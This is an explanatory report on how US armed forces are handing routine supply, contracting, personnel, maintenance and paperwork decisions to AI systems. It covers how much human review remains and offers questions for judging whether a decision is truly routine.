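# Handing routine military decisions to AI: what is delegated, what oversight remains and what can go wrong

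## What a non-mission-critical military decision is

Most decisions in an armed force are small, such as ordering a part, choosing which truck goes into the workshop first, correcting a pay record, wording a report or closing a network alert. A non-mission-critical decision is one that people expect can go wrong or come late without causing a military operation to fail. The term is a working label with no settled legal meaning. Armed forces have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) prepare such decisions and sometimes make them, while their leaders promise that people will keep making the decisions that determine whether a mission succeeds. Most of the public evidence is American and concerns the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War.

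### One spare part, from request to order

Suppose a mechanic in a US Army unit finds a cracked hose on a truck. The unit enters a request in the Global Combat Support System–Army (GCSS-Army), the service's supply and maintenance software. The request goes to a finance check with the label ZPARK and stays there until the Army has committed the money. The next step is the "release strategy". According to the U.S. Army's *Army Sustainment Command's role in replacing the Standard Army Retail Supply System*, rules in the software check for costly orders, excessive quantities, sensitive or restricted items and particular goods such as compasses and laptops. Materiel managers verify the resulting codes, of which there are eight, before they process the purchase. The local supply support activity (roughly, the unit's warehouse) then handles the order or sends it to another source of supply, and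 the unit later sees a shipping date.

People make decisions at several points along this path. The mechanic or a supervisor decides that the truck needs the hose, someone is accountable for the spending, and a manager releases the order. Following up on a late order also requires decisions. The U.S. Army's *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts* describes units that allowed up to two weeks for these steps and found some parts stuck at one status for weeks. In other cases, the current order was still tied to an old document number, such as one from 2015 or 2017, and staff had to find the number and clear it.

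An AI system could act at almost any step of an order. It could predict that the hose will fail next month, fill in the request, suggest a quantity, notice the stale document number, or release any order below a price limit. Officials of the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's central supplier, have described a more modest use. The agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and some weapon parts take two to five years to reach a unit. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the agency wants to use predictive analytics to spot needs earlier and inform its purchasing. In that account, the software helps buyers, who still place the orders.

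### What "mission critical" means in US law

US law distinguishes between mission-critical and routine uses, but for information systems rather than decisions. The U.S. Code's section *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) defines a "national security system" as a federal telecommunications or information system that involves intelligence, cryptology, command and control of forces or equipment integral to a weapon, or that is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". The definition, which dates from 1996, excludes routine administrative and business applications from that last category, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exclusion applies only to that category, so a logistics program that also involves command and control would still count as a national security system. The classification determines which federal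 rules on managing information technology apply.

The US standards agency, NIST, defines *mission critical* more broadly. Its glossary entry covers every national security system and any other system holding information whose loss, misuse or alteration would have a "debilitating impact" on an agency's mission. A personnel database that Congress left out could qualify under this definition.

The Pentagon uses the same vocabulary when it buys systems. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8580.1* (2004), an instruction on building information security into purchases, was still on the *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), which shows the rules in force and is published by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. A 2015 instruction, quoted by the blogger ericskiff (2019), sorted systems into mission-critical, mission-essential and mission-support. A mission-critical system was a national security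 system whose loss would stop warfighting operations or direct support to them. The blogger also quotes an older grade that is about as close as official language comes to "non-mission-critical". It covers systems whose failure a force can absorb "without significant impacts on mission effectiveness or operational readiness", where the harm might be a delay to services that support routine activities.

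The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.82, Acquisition of Information Technology* (2020) required a written cybersecurity strategy for every system, but the legal basis depended on the system's grade. A statute of 2000 imposed the requirement on mission-critical and mission-essential systems, while Pentagon regulation alone imposed it on all others. The Pentagon replaced this version in June 2023, and DefenseScoop quoted a spokesman explaining that information technology "is not just a back-office function".

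All of these grades apply to systems. Some Pentagon rules are slightly more detailed. The 2020 instruction had programme managers identify critical functions and components inside a system, and Department of Defense policy on mission assurance sets priorities among capabilities, assets and "mission essential functions". None of these rules grades individual decisions, yet one system can handle decisions of very different importance. GCSS-Army would process an order for a hose on a spare truck and an order for the same hose on the only vehicle able to tow a convoy out of trouble. A command-and-control network is mission-critical by any of these definitions, but its users also need password resets. An official therefore cannot tell from a system's grade whether a given decision is routine, and people dispute how often the answer stays the same from one week to the next.

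### Drafting, recommending and deciding

A program that fills in the requisition form for a truck hose is drafting. One that compares the truck's repair history with the stock on the shelf and proposes ordering two hoses by Friday is recommending. This is decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides. The decision is the act that makes the order take effect, by committing the money or releasing the goods. It is delegated if no person approves that particular order first.

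*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data and can do more of the work that precedes a choice, including generating and ranking the options. This makes recommending harder to distinguish from deciding. A materiel manager with four hundred more orders to clear before lunch still formally decides, but may simply accept the supplier at the top of the list. One of the main objections the paper lists is the worry that the framing of options weakens judgment.

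Delegation is also old and doesn't require AI. A stock rule that reorders hoses whenever fewer than ten remain is making delegated decisions. Whoever set that threshold can predict what the rule will do, but it is much harder to predict what a system that has learned from past orders, or a language model reading free text, will do. For similar reasons, Wood and colleagues argue that people should name the particular system and its use instead of debating "AI" in general, since a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. By contrast, US officials were by October 2026 using "super intelligence", or SI, as the administration's new term for AI of any kind.

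An AI agent uses software tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. If someone asks why a hose is late, a chatbot answers the question, while an agent could look up the order, find the old document number, cancel it, resubmit the request and email the mechanic. These steps involve several small decisions, and a person may approve all of them, only the last one, or none. The usual names for these arrangements describe the person's role.

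| Arrangement | What the agent does with the hose order | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Prepares the order and waits | Approves or rejects each order before it takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Places the order by itself | Watches, and can stop or reverse it |
| Sample review | Places the order by itself | Checks only a share of orders, usually afterwards |

The order stays undelegated only with a human in the loop. Officials sometimes use the phrase more loosely. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a human in the loop safeguards all of its agents' work. He also said that the agents check in daily with a human team that reviews what they did. A daily check could mean that the team approves each action or that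 it inspects the work afterward, and these are different arrangements under the definitions above.

The value of any review arrangement depends on whether the reviewer notices mistakes. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions a reviewer notices among those they review. A manager who reviews twenty wrong orders and stops fifteen has a catch rate of 75 per cent. If the same manager reviews only a random one in twenty orders, fewer than four in every hundred wrong orders get caught. Reviewers err in two ways. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a manager might release forty hoses for a unit with four trucks because the screen showed green. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the machine's advice when it is right, as when the manager overrules a sound forecast and a truck stands idle.

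### An early map of military AI away from the trigger

Diplomats have discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons. Grand-Clément (2023) tried to identify its other uses in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She used the literature, interviews and a workshop with technical and military experts to list 18 "upstream" tasks, meaning tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target.

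| Area | Upstream tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control | Analyse targets; choose weapons and the quantity needed; assess weapon effects; estimate collateral damage and how to reduce it; develop the mission plan; plan for contingencies; plan and adapt manoeuvres; assess the campaign's impact |
| Information management | Clean and combine surveillance data; analyse that data; analyse own, friendly and enemy capabilities; analyse the environment; draw out the key points; pass information along the chain of command; manage information and communication security |
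| Logistics | Support deployment with equipment, people and transport; assess the condition and performance of people and equipment |
| Training | Run training and simulation |

The list only partly matches the idea of a routine decision. Upstream tasks are not always routine, and the first four are one step away from a strike. Grand-Clément also deliberately left out the daily running of the institution, including payroll, human resources and fraud detection, where much of the paperwork is. The list overlaps with non-mission-critical work in logistics, training and parts of information management. Her logistics examples include scheduling staff rotations, finding cracks in propeller blades from photographs, and recommending which equipment to acquire, so the spare-part order belongs in that category.

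She was mapping what was technically feasible at the time and up to about 2035, not what any army had adopted. As for adoption, she observed that decision makers may find AI in upstream tasks less controversial because it is less visible, which makes its introduction there more likely. Her experts could not settle whether tasks labelled "low-risk" need meaningful human control, or which tasks can best tolerate a machine's errors, if any can.

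### Why delegation is likely to grow

American policy now pushes hard in that direction. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to become an "AI-first" force "from front to back" (Department of War, 2026). Two of the seven "pace-setting projects" he named concern office and support work. They are GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal for commercial generative AI models and user-built agents, and Enterprise Agents, which is to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely across the department's business processes. Hegseth also called for redesigning work as if current AI had existed when the work was first devised, which is a larger change than adding a tool to an existing process. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not reliably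 do what people intend.

The incentives may matter more than the slogans. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which both spreads AI use in the Pentagon and houses its division for responsible AI, to measure how fast each project deploys and how quickly it completes an operational cycle. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Requiring a person to approve each routine decision slows the cycle, so a manager who watches these measures has a reason to move that person from in the loop to on the loop. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. If the cybersecurity rules still follow the 2020 pattern, the board could waive the written strategy for a routine system but not for a mission-critical one.

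Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. On a plain reading, this includes the responsible AI tenets, six Pentagon principles from 2021 for governing, testing, buying and monitoring AI. The unclassified text does not specify which decisions an agent may make without approval. Annett and Giordano nonetheless see the push as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority" in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University. This is an interpretation of where the policy leads, and it is plausible given the incentives.

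Uptake has been fast. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for unclassified work. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). This tool lets staff who cannot program create an agent by describing a task in ordinary language. The Department of War offered it to all three million personnel (*Launch of Agent Designer*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

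Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said perhaps 80,000 people across the department used AI before the portal. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1.5 million "daily" users for June. By early July, Stanley was citing 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The latest count, from 23 September, is up to 2 million people a week in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* and slightly more in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

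The series mixes counts of daily users, weekly users and unspecified "users", so it shows steep growth but not a reliable rate. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted in June that adoption was still under 50 per cent. A 1,775 per cent rise from 80,000 gives exactly 1.5 million, so the percentage is probably the June user count restated.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that users had built over 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions by mid-April. A session is one person using one agent once. An official put the rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, which means the average agent ran less than twice a week. A few popular agents may account for thousands of sessions each, so many of the rest probably sat idle. The most popular uses included drafting after-action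 reports and staff estimates, which a person is supposed to review before submitting them.

None of these numbers shows how many decisions the Pentagon has delegated. Two million people could use GenAI.mil every week to draft memos without delegating any decisions. An agent allowed to release spare-part orders below a price limit could make thousands of delegated decisions a week but would count as only one agent.

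## Which decisions armed forces are handing to AI

Individual systems show the extent of delegation better than user counts do. Delegation has gone furthest in supply and contracting, where software was making minor decisions without a clerk years before the Pentagon had a chatbot. The newer AI systems in personnel, reporting and security paperwork mostly answer questions or draft text. All the cases below are American, and most of the figures come from the office that runs the system or the company that sells it.

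### Supply

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supports between $55 billion and $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, according to MeriTalk. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously there, a figure provided by the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts. "Agentic" implies that the bots work out their own steps towards a goal, but the agency's other accounts suggest that most of them are simpler than that.

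Ten months earlier the agency already counted "nearly 200 automations". *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), an article for the agency's news service, described them as robotic process automation, meaning software that follows a fixed script through the screens and forms a clerk would otherwise use. *DLA leverages robotic automations to empower employees* (Defense Logistics Agency, 2021) dates the first "unattended" bots, which run with no person involved, to 2018. By March 2021 the agency had 111 automations, and about 80 per cent ran unattended, using digital certificates to log in to other systems.

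Molinaro also reported a plan to expand the bots by 20 per cent a year, which would have produced about 230 by September 2026. The count stayed at "nearly 200" while the label changed from "automations" to "agentic-AI bots", which suggests that the old bots were renamed rather than that new ones were added. GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates* reports that in 2025 Roberts also used "nearly 200" for the number of AI ideas that staff had submitted after a hackathon.

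Roberts's own remarks from earlier in 2026 support this. In February he said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that the goal was for AI to be a decision enabler, not a decision maker (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). A month later, he spoke of the "digital employee" as something still to come (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026, *A conversation with the chief information officer*). Even in August, the head of the agency's new centre for AI adoption described agents that run in the background and flag items for attention as a further step (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). Some true agents are probably in service, as GovCIO Media & Research's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that the agency has deployed AI agents in customer service and in its IT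 infrastructure. But they are unlikely to make up most of the 200.

The best evidence of what the bots may decide on their own comes from one branch, DLA Weapons Support. Bots there route referrals, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery, generate reports and clean up records after a contract award (Skelton, 2026, *Bot boost*). Sending a supplier a notice is a delegated decision, but the bot has very little discretion because it follows a rule that staff wrote. None of these accounts describes a bot that chooses a supplier or sets a quantity on its own judgement.

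"Citizen developers", employees who know the work and have learned to write the automation, build the bots. They interview the staff who do a task, map each step and then test the bot under conditions where it should succeed and where it should fail. They keep the test plans and demonstration videos for auditors. Skelton describes these pre-release checks in some detail but does not say who inspects the bots' finished work or how an employee reverses a mistaken action.

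Molinaro put the savings at 300,000 working hours a year across the agency, equal to about 144 full-time jobs at 2,080 hours each. The average bot saves 1,500 hours a year, which is less than one full-time employee works. Skelton credited the Weapons Support team with completing 75,000 records and saving 18,000 hours, or a little over 14 minutes a record. Both articles come from the agency.

When military customers ring the help desk to ask where an order is, staff may have to search 24 or 25 systems to find out, Roberts told GovCIO. A virtual assistant can now answer some of these questions without staff help. Roberts also wants customers to be able to cancel orders themselves through an online portal. The customer would then make the decision and could see at once if the software made a mistake, which is a better safeguard than most of the back-office bots have.

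Other supply tools are only proposals. ExecutiveGov's *DLA Troop Support Teams Pitch AI, Digital Workforce Concepts* describes a staff course in early 2026 at which one team presented VALOR, a tool that would warn buyers when a supplier looked likely to fail. The tool would make recommendations, but a buyer would still decide whether to look for another source.

### Contracting and finance

The agency's most consequential delegation may be its automated contract ordering, which doesn't involve agents. Roberts said in late 2025 that it handled "about 10,000 automated contract orders per day" (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025), a rate of more than three million a year. Each completed order commits public money. If an order, such as one for a truck hose, satisfies the software's rules, it goes through. Otherwise, the software "kicks out"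 the order for a person to fix.

Roberts described the next step as keeping more orders in the automated stream. Fewer orders could be kicked out of that stream because the agency had cleaned up its data, so that good orders no longer stall over a mismatched part number, or because the software had begun to pass doubtful orders. A manager who tracks only the number of kick-outs cannot tell which has happened. Someone would have to check a sample of the orders that went through.

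For this kind of work, the agency has preferred "deterministic" models, which always give the same output for the same input. It looked at tools such as ChatGPT and concluded that its main logistics work needed something more accurate and predictable. Faults in a predictable model are easier to trace and to reproduce in a test, but a wrong rule will keep producing the same wrong order until somebody notices.

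The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) spoke of automating "millions of acquisition actions" while keeping people at the centre of "every mission-critical decision", in text that accompanied one of its videos. *The Human-AI Advantage* (SLDinfo, 2026) reposted the text. The agency made no such promise about other decisions, which leaves room for it to hand them to AI.

Vincent (2026) reported in October, in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, that AI agents inform procurement plans at Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the US hub for defence against small drones. This is decision support, but it may have more effect than thousands of automated hose orders, because a plan determines what the task force will later try to buy.

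Finance is an obvious candidate for further delegation. ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence's CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* reports that Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence (no connection with DLA's Roberts), said staff functions such as finance, resourcing and policy writing are much faster to equip with off-the-shelf AI than front-line units are. His remark is weak evidence that the Army is delegating payments, because it concerns how quickly the Army can install the software and see a return, which an office could achieve with a system that only drafts budget tables.

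### Maintenance

Predictive maintenance uses repair histories and sensor readings to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. Molinaro reported that DLA uses AI this way to reduce downtime, but gave no results. Judging how well the system works would require knowing what share of real failures it predicted and what share of its warnings were false. A missed hose failure can leave a truck broken down on the road, while a false warning can lead a mechanic to spend an afternoon replacing a sound hose.

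The largest publicly described maintenance deployment is in the Air Force. The software company Salesforce said in July 2026 that the 441st Vehicle Support Chain Operations Squadron had adopted its Missionforce platform to help manage more than 84,000 vehicles, worth $13.5 billion, across nearly 389 locations. Military Times (2026) repeated the claim. "Help manage" could mean anything from a dashboard to an agent that books repairs, and the figures don't measure the software's effect on the fleet.

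Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026) describes how an agent could order spare parts. Equipment reports a failing component, and the agent compares readiness logs with worldwide stocks, finds that the local depot is short of the part and raises a purchase order "for human review". That review keeps a human in the loop. In the same release, Salesforce also promises agents that can "trigger corrective action autonomously" within established guardrails. A buyer would have to choose between the two arrangements, and the release doesn't indicate whether the Air Force squadron's agents order parts or, if they do, which arrangement it has chosen.

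Salesforce bases its case for the product on a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that 74 per cent of Air Force aircraft missed their depot maintenance deadlines. The company blames this largely on unforeseen parts shortages and disconnected data. An AI agent could help where someone ordered parts late or did not see stock in another warehouse. It could do much less about weapon parts that take years to make.

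Combining maintenance data also creates a security problem. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example that Garrett Lee, who sells security products for Broadcom, gave in November 2026. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks it a routine maintenance question about which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days. The answer would list weak points in the force that no single document had contained, and could be more sensitive than anything the system was given.

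### Personnel and recruiting

The US Army Human Resources Command handles assignments, promotions, benefits and records. In August 2026 Salesforce announced that the command would deploy the company's "autonomous AI agents". According to Salesforce's *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support* (2026), the agents will answer routine questions around the clock, summarise case histories, find relevant policy and help route cases. The company says specialists will "retain decision-making authority" over benefits and other sensitive matters.

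The company said that the Defense Department and the command had approved the agents for work with sensitive military information, Military Times reported. According to DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026), the platform received an Impact Level 5 authorisation, which allows it to store and process controlled unclassified information and unclassified data from national security systems. The authorisation is only a judgement about data security. It does not give an agent authority to decide a pay claim or show that the agent's answers are correct.

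Answering questions is one of two planned tasks that involve more delegation than they seem to. Suppose a soldier asks at midnight whether a missing evaluation will hold up a promotion file, and the agent wrongly replies that it won't. The soldier relies on that answer and misses the deadline, although nobody at the command made a decision or approved the reply. The specialist who could have corrected it may never learn of the conversation unless the command samples the transcripts.

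The other decision is when to route a case to a specialist. Salesforce writes that complex matters "can still be routed" to specialists, which leaves open who recognises that a matter is complex. If the agent does, specialists have authority over only the sensitive decisions it sends them. The company's listed safeguards are that agents use only data approved in advance and follow prescribed workflows. These would stop an agent from looking up the wrong person's medical record, but would do less for a soldier whose complicated question sounds simple.

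Some evidence suggests that this weakness is real. Military Times cites an early review of the commercial version by Ryan Von, who writes for a publication that follows Salesforce products. Von found that the AI did best on routine, keyword-based requests and struggled with more complex ones, such as those for personalised recommendations. His review is one person's impression of demonstrations outside the military, but the weakness would matter to soldiers and veterans, who often turn to a personnel office because their case is unusual.

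Press reports of the gains differ from Salesforce's release. In the release, Salesforce projects that the command's new case-handling platform will save $6 million a year "before a single Agentforce agent is deployed to production", but Military Times credited the same $6 million to the agents. Salesforce also projects more than 55 million agent conversations a month at full scale, while DefenseScoop reported a company executive's estimate that the command was already managing that many. The number looks high even as a projection. Salesforce puts the population served at 9.2 million people, who would need to average about six conversations a month each with an office that resolves some 600,000 cases a year.

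The more believable figure is 1,500 cases a day, which the agents are expected to summarize so that analysts need not read long case histories. An analyst still formally makes each decision but relies on the summary, so omitting one letter from 2019 can change the outcome.

The release lists promotions among the "career-defining decisions" for which people depend on the command, but it does not include screening files for promotion boards among the agents' tasks. For recruiting, Salesforce goes further and proposes agents that would analyse applicant files, flag problems with security clearance or readiness, and arrange personalised messages to move highly qualified candidates along faster. A recruiter could overrule any of these flags, but an applicant whom the software ranked low might hear from the Army later than others and would have no particular decision to contest.

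Army recruiters already use a more modest tool, a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that answers from a curated collection of approved Army procedures and system guidance. The Army built it in under three months. At a conference that MeriTalk covered in November, Army IT specialist Mark Rodriguez said recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process the waiver. The chatbot makes a recommendation and the recruiter files the paperwork. Rodriguez said it saves senior recruiters and station commanders from repeated questions and cuts unnecessary help-desk tickets, but MeriTalk's article gives no figures for either. Whoever processes the application should notice a wrong answer about a waiver. However, if the chatbot wrongly tells a recruiter that no waiver exists, the applicant is turned away and there is no application to check.

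### Reports and staff work

The GenAI.mil Task Force is a Pentagon team that temporarily joins military units and builds AI tools with them. At the same November conference, its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, described the Spot Report Agent, which the team built with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military for the White House task force on the football World Cup. A spot report is a brief account of something that has just happened. Hetrick said the tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, which gave officials more time to coordinate their response.

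An agent that turns a caller's notes into a formatted report is drafting, as long as somebody reads the report before it goes out. Ninety seconds is enough time to read a short report, but not much time to call back and ask whether the caller meant the north or south gate. Hetrick's figure does not show whether the 90 seconds include such a check, so the quicker process may do the same work faster or skip some of it.

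The team developed the second tool in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, working beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. Hetrick said that it cut a "cyber workflow" from 100 hours to 15, and that the cyber officers involved then helped to spread its use. MeriTalk does not report what the workflow was or which decisions it included. If the work was compiling a list of known weaknesses in the division's computers, the agent would be drafting the list, and would be making decisions only if it also closed the entries it judged harmless.

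The same task force has put AI agents into the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports a claim by the Pentagon's research office that the agents cut workflows there from days to minutes. It also describes staff using GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress. In principle, drafting is the lightest form of delegation, but how much is delegated in practice depends on whether the official who signs the draft has the knowledge and time to disagree with it.

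### Software security approvals

Before a new program can run on a military network, an official must grant it an "authority to operate", which means accepting whatever security risk remains. The process can take up to two years, by which time the software may be out of date. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to automate parts of it. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now have people typing "massive pages of documents".

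Stanley was talking about paperwork, so the agents draft the documents and the official still grants or refuses permission. He gave no measurement of the time saved. The whole process can take two years in a bad case, which includes testing, correcting faults and waiting for a reviewer. The pilot could save months if writing takes up most of that time, but if the delay is mainly in waiting for review, faster drafting will lengthen the queue and may encourage the reviewer to skim.

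The agents themselves need the same kind of approval. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 instruction that limits Pentagon organisations to AI services with formal cybersecurity authorisation. The instruction requires security testing and review of any code that AI generates. Such a rule is easier to write for code than for prose, because a test can show that a program fails, while an incorrect sentence in a compliance document, such as a claim that an administrator installed a security patch last March, reads just as well as a correct one.

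### The adopters' case

Officials who favour delegation cite a shortage of staff. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, said that a resignation programme had reduced the workforce just as the conflict with Iran added to its workload. According to Collins, the department responded by deploying the agents built on GenAI.mil. One team told Glassman that it lacked the staff to write a report that Congress had ordered. He told it to use GenAI.mil and do its best, and a week later the team called the result its best report in five years. An office that short of staff may be unable to produce a report without AI.

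Another argument for using AI is that it could reduce backlogs and speed up work. In its release, Salesforce describes veterans who wait days for a callback and families seeking answers while a relative is deployed. Delays can affect pay, promotion and healthcare. At DLA, analysts spend much of their time gathering data from separate systems before they can analyse it. Major General Stephanie Howard, who directs the agency's new AI centre, warned that DLA "could become irrelevant" if it ignored the technology. Adarryl Roberts also cites the need to keep pace with China and Russia.

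Roberts gave a good reason in February not to wait for flawless systems: "We are already making decisions based on imperfect data." The Army's supply system, for example, contained stale document numbers that people had left there. A bot should be compared with a clerk on an ordinary working day, who mistypes part numbers when tired and may read a policy differently from another clerk.

Officials also say that they are not trying to cut jobs. Howard expects frightened employees to be the agency's main obstacle, and she tells them to picture a frustrating procedure that an agent could do for them. After a resignation programme, staff may reasonably wonder whether their jobs are safe. The promise also matters for oversight, because if experienced people leave instead of moving to harder work, the agency loses those best able to recognise a bad order and check the bots.

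Mario Roberts argued instead that the Army would only learn by using AI. He admitted that it had recently deployed AI using an approach it later realised was wrong for that model, but he still thought it should move quickly. Learning by use is sensible when somebody detects the mistakes and can reverse them. A badly formatted briefing is easy to notice and fix, but the organisation will only find and correct a wrong notice sent to a supplier, or a claim that a veteran gave up on, if it checks for them.

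### Hours saved and errors made

The strongest argument for delegation is that it saves time, and its sponsors have measured little else. None of the gains reported above comes with an error rate for either the system or the clerks it relieves. Without both error rates, nobody can tell whether the system does the work better than the clerks or only faster.

Molinaro described some of DLA's bots as operating "24/7 without human error". A bot will not mistype a part number through fatigue, but it can apply an outdated rule or act on a bad record, and it will repeat the mistake consistently, day and night. Marcus Miller, one of the agency's citizen developers, told Skelton that the work had shown him how dependent everything is on "clean data and clear policy". DLA was still cleaning up its data in October 2026.

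Even a low error rate matters at this volume. If 1 per cent of 10,000 automated contract orders a day were wrong, the agency would make 100 wrong orders daily. Correcting errors also reduces the time saved. The Weapons Support bots save about 14.4 minutes a record. If correcting a bad record took one employee an eight-hour day, that saving would disappear once the bots' error rate was 3 percentage points higher than the clerks'. The difference may well be far smaller, since the bots follow simple rules and their builders test them. There is less reason to assume this of a language model that answers personnel questions.

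The Defense Logistics Agency lists bias and overreliance among the limitations of AI, and it tracks its AI projects centrally. It also has the records to run a better test. Experienced buyers could check a few hundred orders that went through automatically, mixed with orders that clerks handled, without knowing which were which. This would take a tiny fraction of the 300,000 hours the agency says it saves each year.

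The table lists work roughly from most to least delegated. "In use" means an official or a vendor has described the system as operating.

| Field and system | Status | What the system does | What people do | Reported gain, and who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting: DLA's automated orders | In use | Decides, under fixed rules | Fix the orders that the software rejects | About 10,000 orders a day (DLA official) |
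| Supply: DLA's nearly 200 bots | In use | Decide small steps, mostly by script | Write and test the scripts | 300,000 hours a year (DLA) |
| Supply: DLA's virtual assistant | In use | Answers order queries alone | Customers act on the answer | No figure |
| Personnel: Human Resources Command agents | Announced August 2026 | Answer routine questions alone; summarise and help to route cases | Specialists decide sensitive matters that reach them | Projections only (Salesforce) |
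| Maintenance: Air Force vehicle fleet | In use | Helps to manage the fleet; authority unspecified | Unspecified | No figure |
| Cyber: 101st Airborne workflow agent | In use | Unspecified | Unspecified | 100 hours cut to 15 (task force that built it) |
| Maintenance: agent that orders scarce parts | Planned | Prepares a purchase order | Review the order | No figure |
| Recruiting: applicant-file agents | Planned | Flag problems and help to fast-track candidates | Recruiters decide | No figure |
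| Contracting: counter-drone procurement agents | In use | Inform plans | Officials decide what to buy | No figure |
| Supply: VALOR supplier warnings | Proposed | Would recommend | Buyers would decide | No figure |
| Recruiting: Staff Sgt. Star | In use | Recommends waivers and procedures | Recruiters file the paperwork | Fewer questions and tickets, no figure (Army) |
| Reporting: Spot Report Agent | Used for the World Cup | Drafts | Review unspecified | 20 minutes cut to 90 seconds (task force that built it) |
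| Software security: compliance agents | Pilot | Draft documents | An official grants or refuses permission | No figure |

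## How to judge whether a decision is really routine

A computer system's grade doesn't settle whether a decision is routine, so an official who wants to delegate the decision has to assess the decision itself. Six questions can help. They are not an official test, but British guidance covers some of the same issues. *The UK's AI Principles*, a set of cards for defence project teams, has each team describe how its system might fail, who would bear the consequences, how people could misuse it and the drawbacks of not using it.

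It helps to describe the decision narrowly first. "Ordering parts" is too broad to judge, but "ordering hoses under $200 for trucks that have a working substitute" is narrow enough. The decision is routine only if every question has a mild answer. If one answer is serious, the official can leave the decision to a person, or exclude the cases that made it serious and go through the questions again.

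### Six questions

1. *How bad is the worst likely error?* What counts as likely depends on volume. At the Defense Logistics Agency's 10,000 automated orders a day, an error that occurs once in a million orders would happen about every hundred days. The official should picture the worst mistake that could plausibly happen in a year, and should consider harm to people as well as to the mission. A wrong hose may leave a truck idle, whereas a wrong brake part could kill the driver without affecting the outcome of any operation.

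2. *Can someone undo the error, and how soon would anyone notice it?* A correction helps only if the time needed to notice the error, plus the time needed to fix it, is shorter than the time before it causes harm. A clerk who spots a duplicate hose order the same afternoon can cancel it. If the order was for too few hoses, the first person to notice may be a mechanic facing an empty shelf, with weeks to wait for the next delivery. Some errors may never come to light. When software wrongly closes a network alert, the only person who knows may be the intruder.

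3. *Does it affect a person's pay, career, health or liberty?* A decision can be unimportant to the mission and still do serious harm to one person. No operation fails because a corporal goes unpaid in March, but the corporal may miss the rent. US rules on "high-impact" AI draw a similar line. The decision need not come from a personnel office. An attendance record that wrongly shows a soldier as absent could lead to an arrest, and a missing entry in a training file could hold up a promotion.

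4. *What later decisions rely on it?* Most decisions leave a record, and other people use it without knowing how it came about. A mechanic marks a truck as ready, the battalion counts it in its readiness figures, and a planner uses those figures to choose a unit for a convoy. The official should trace the record to the people who use it, and then to the people who use their work. This is probably the hardest question to answer, because the person making an entry rarely sees where it ends up.

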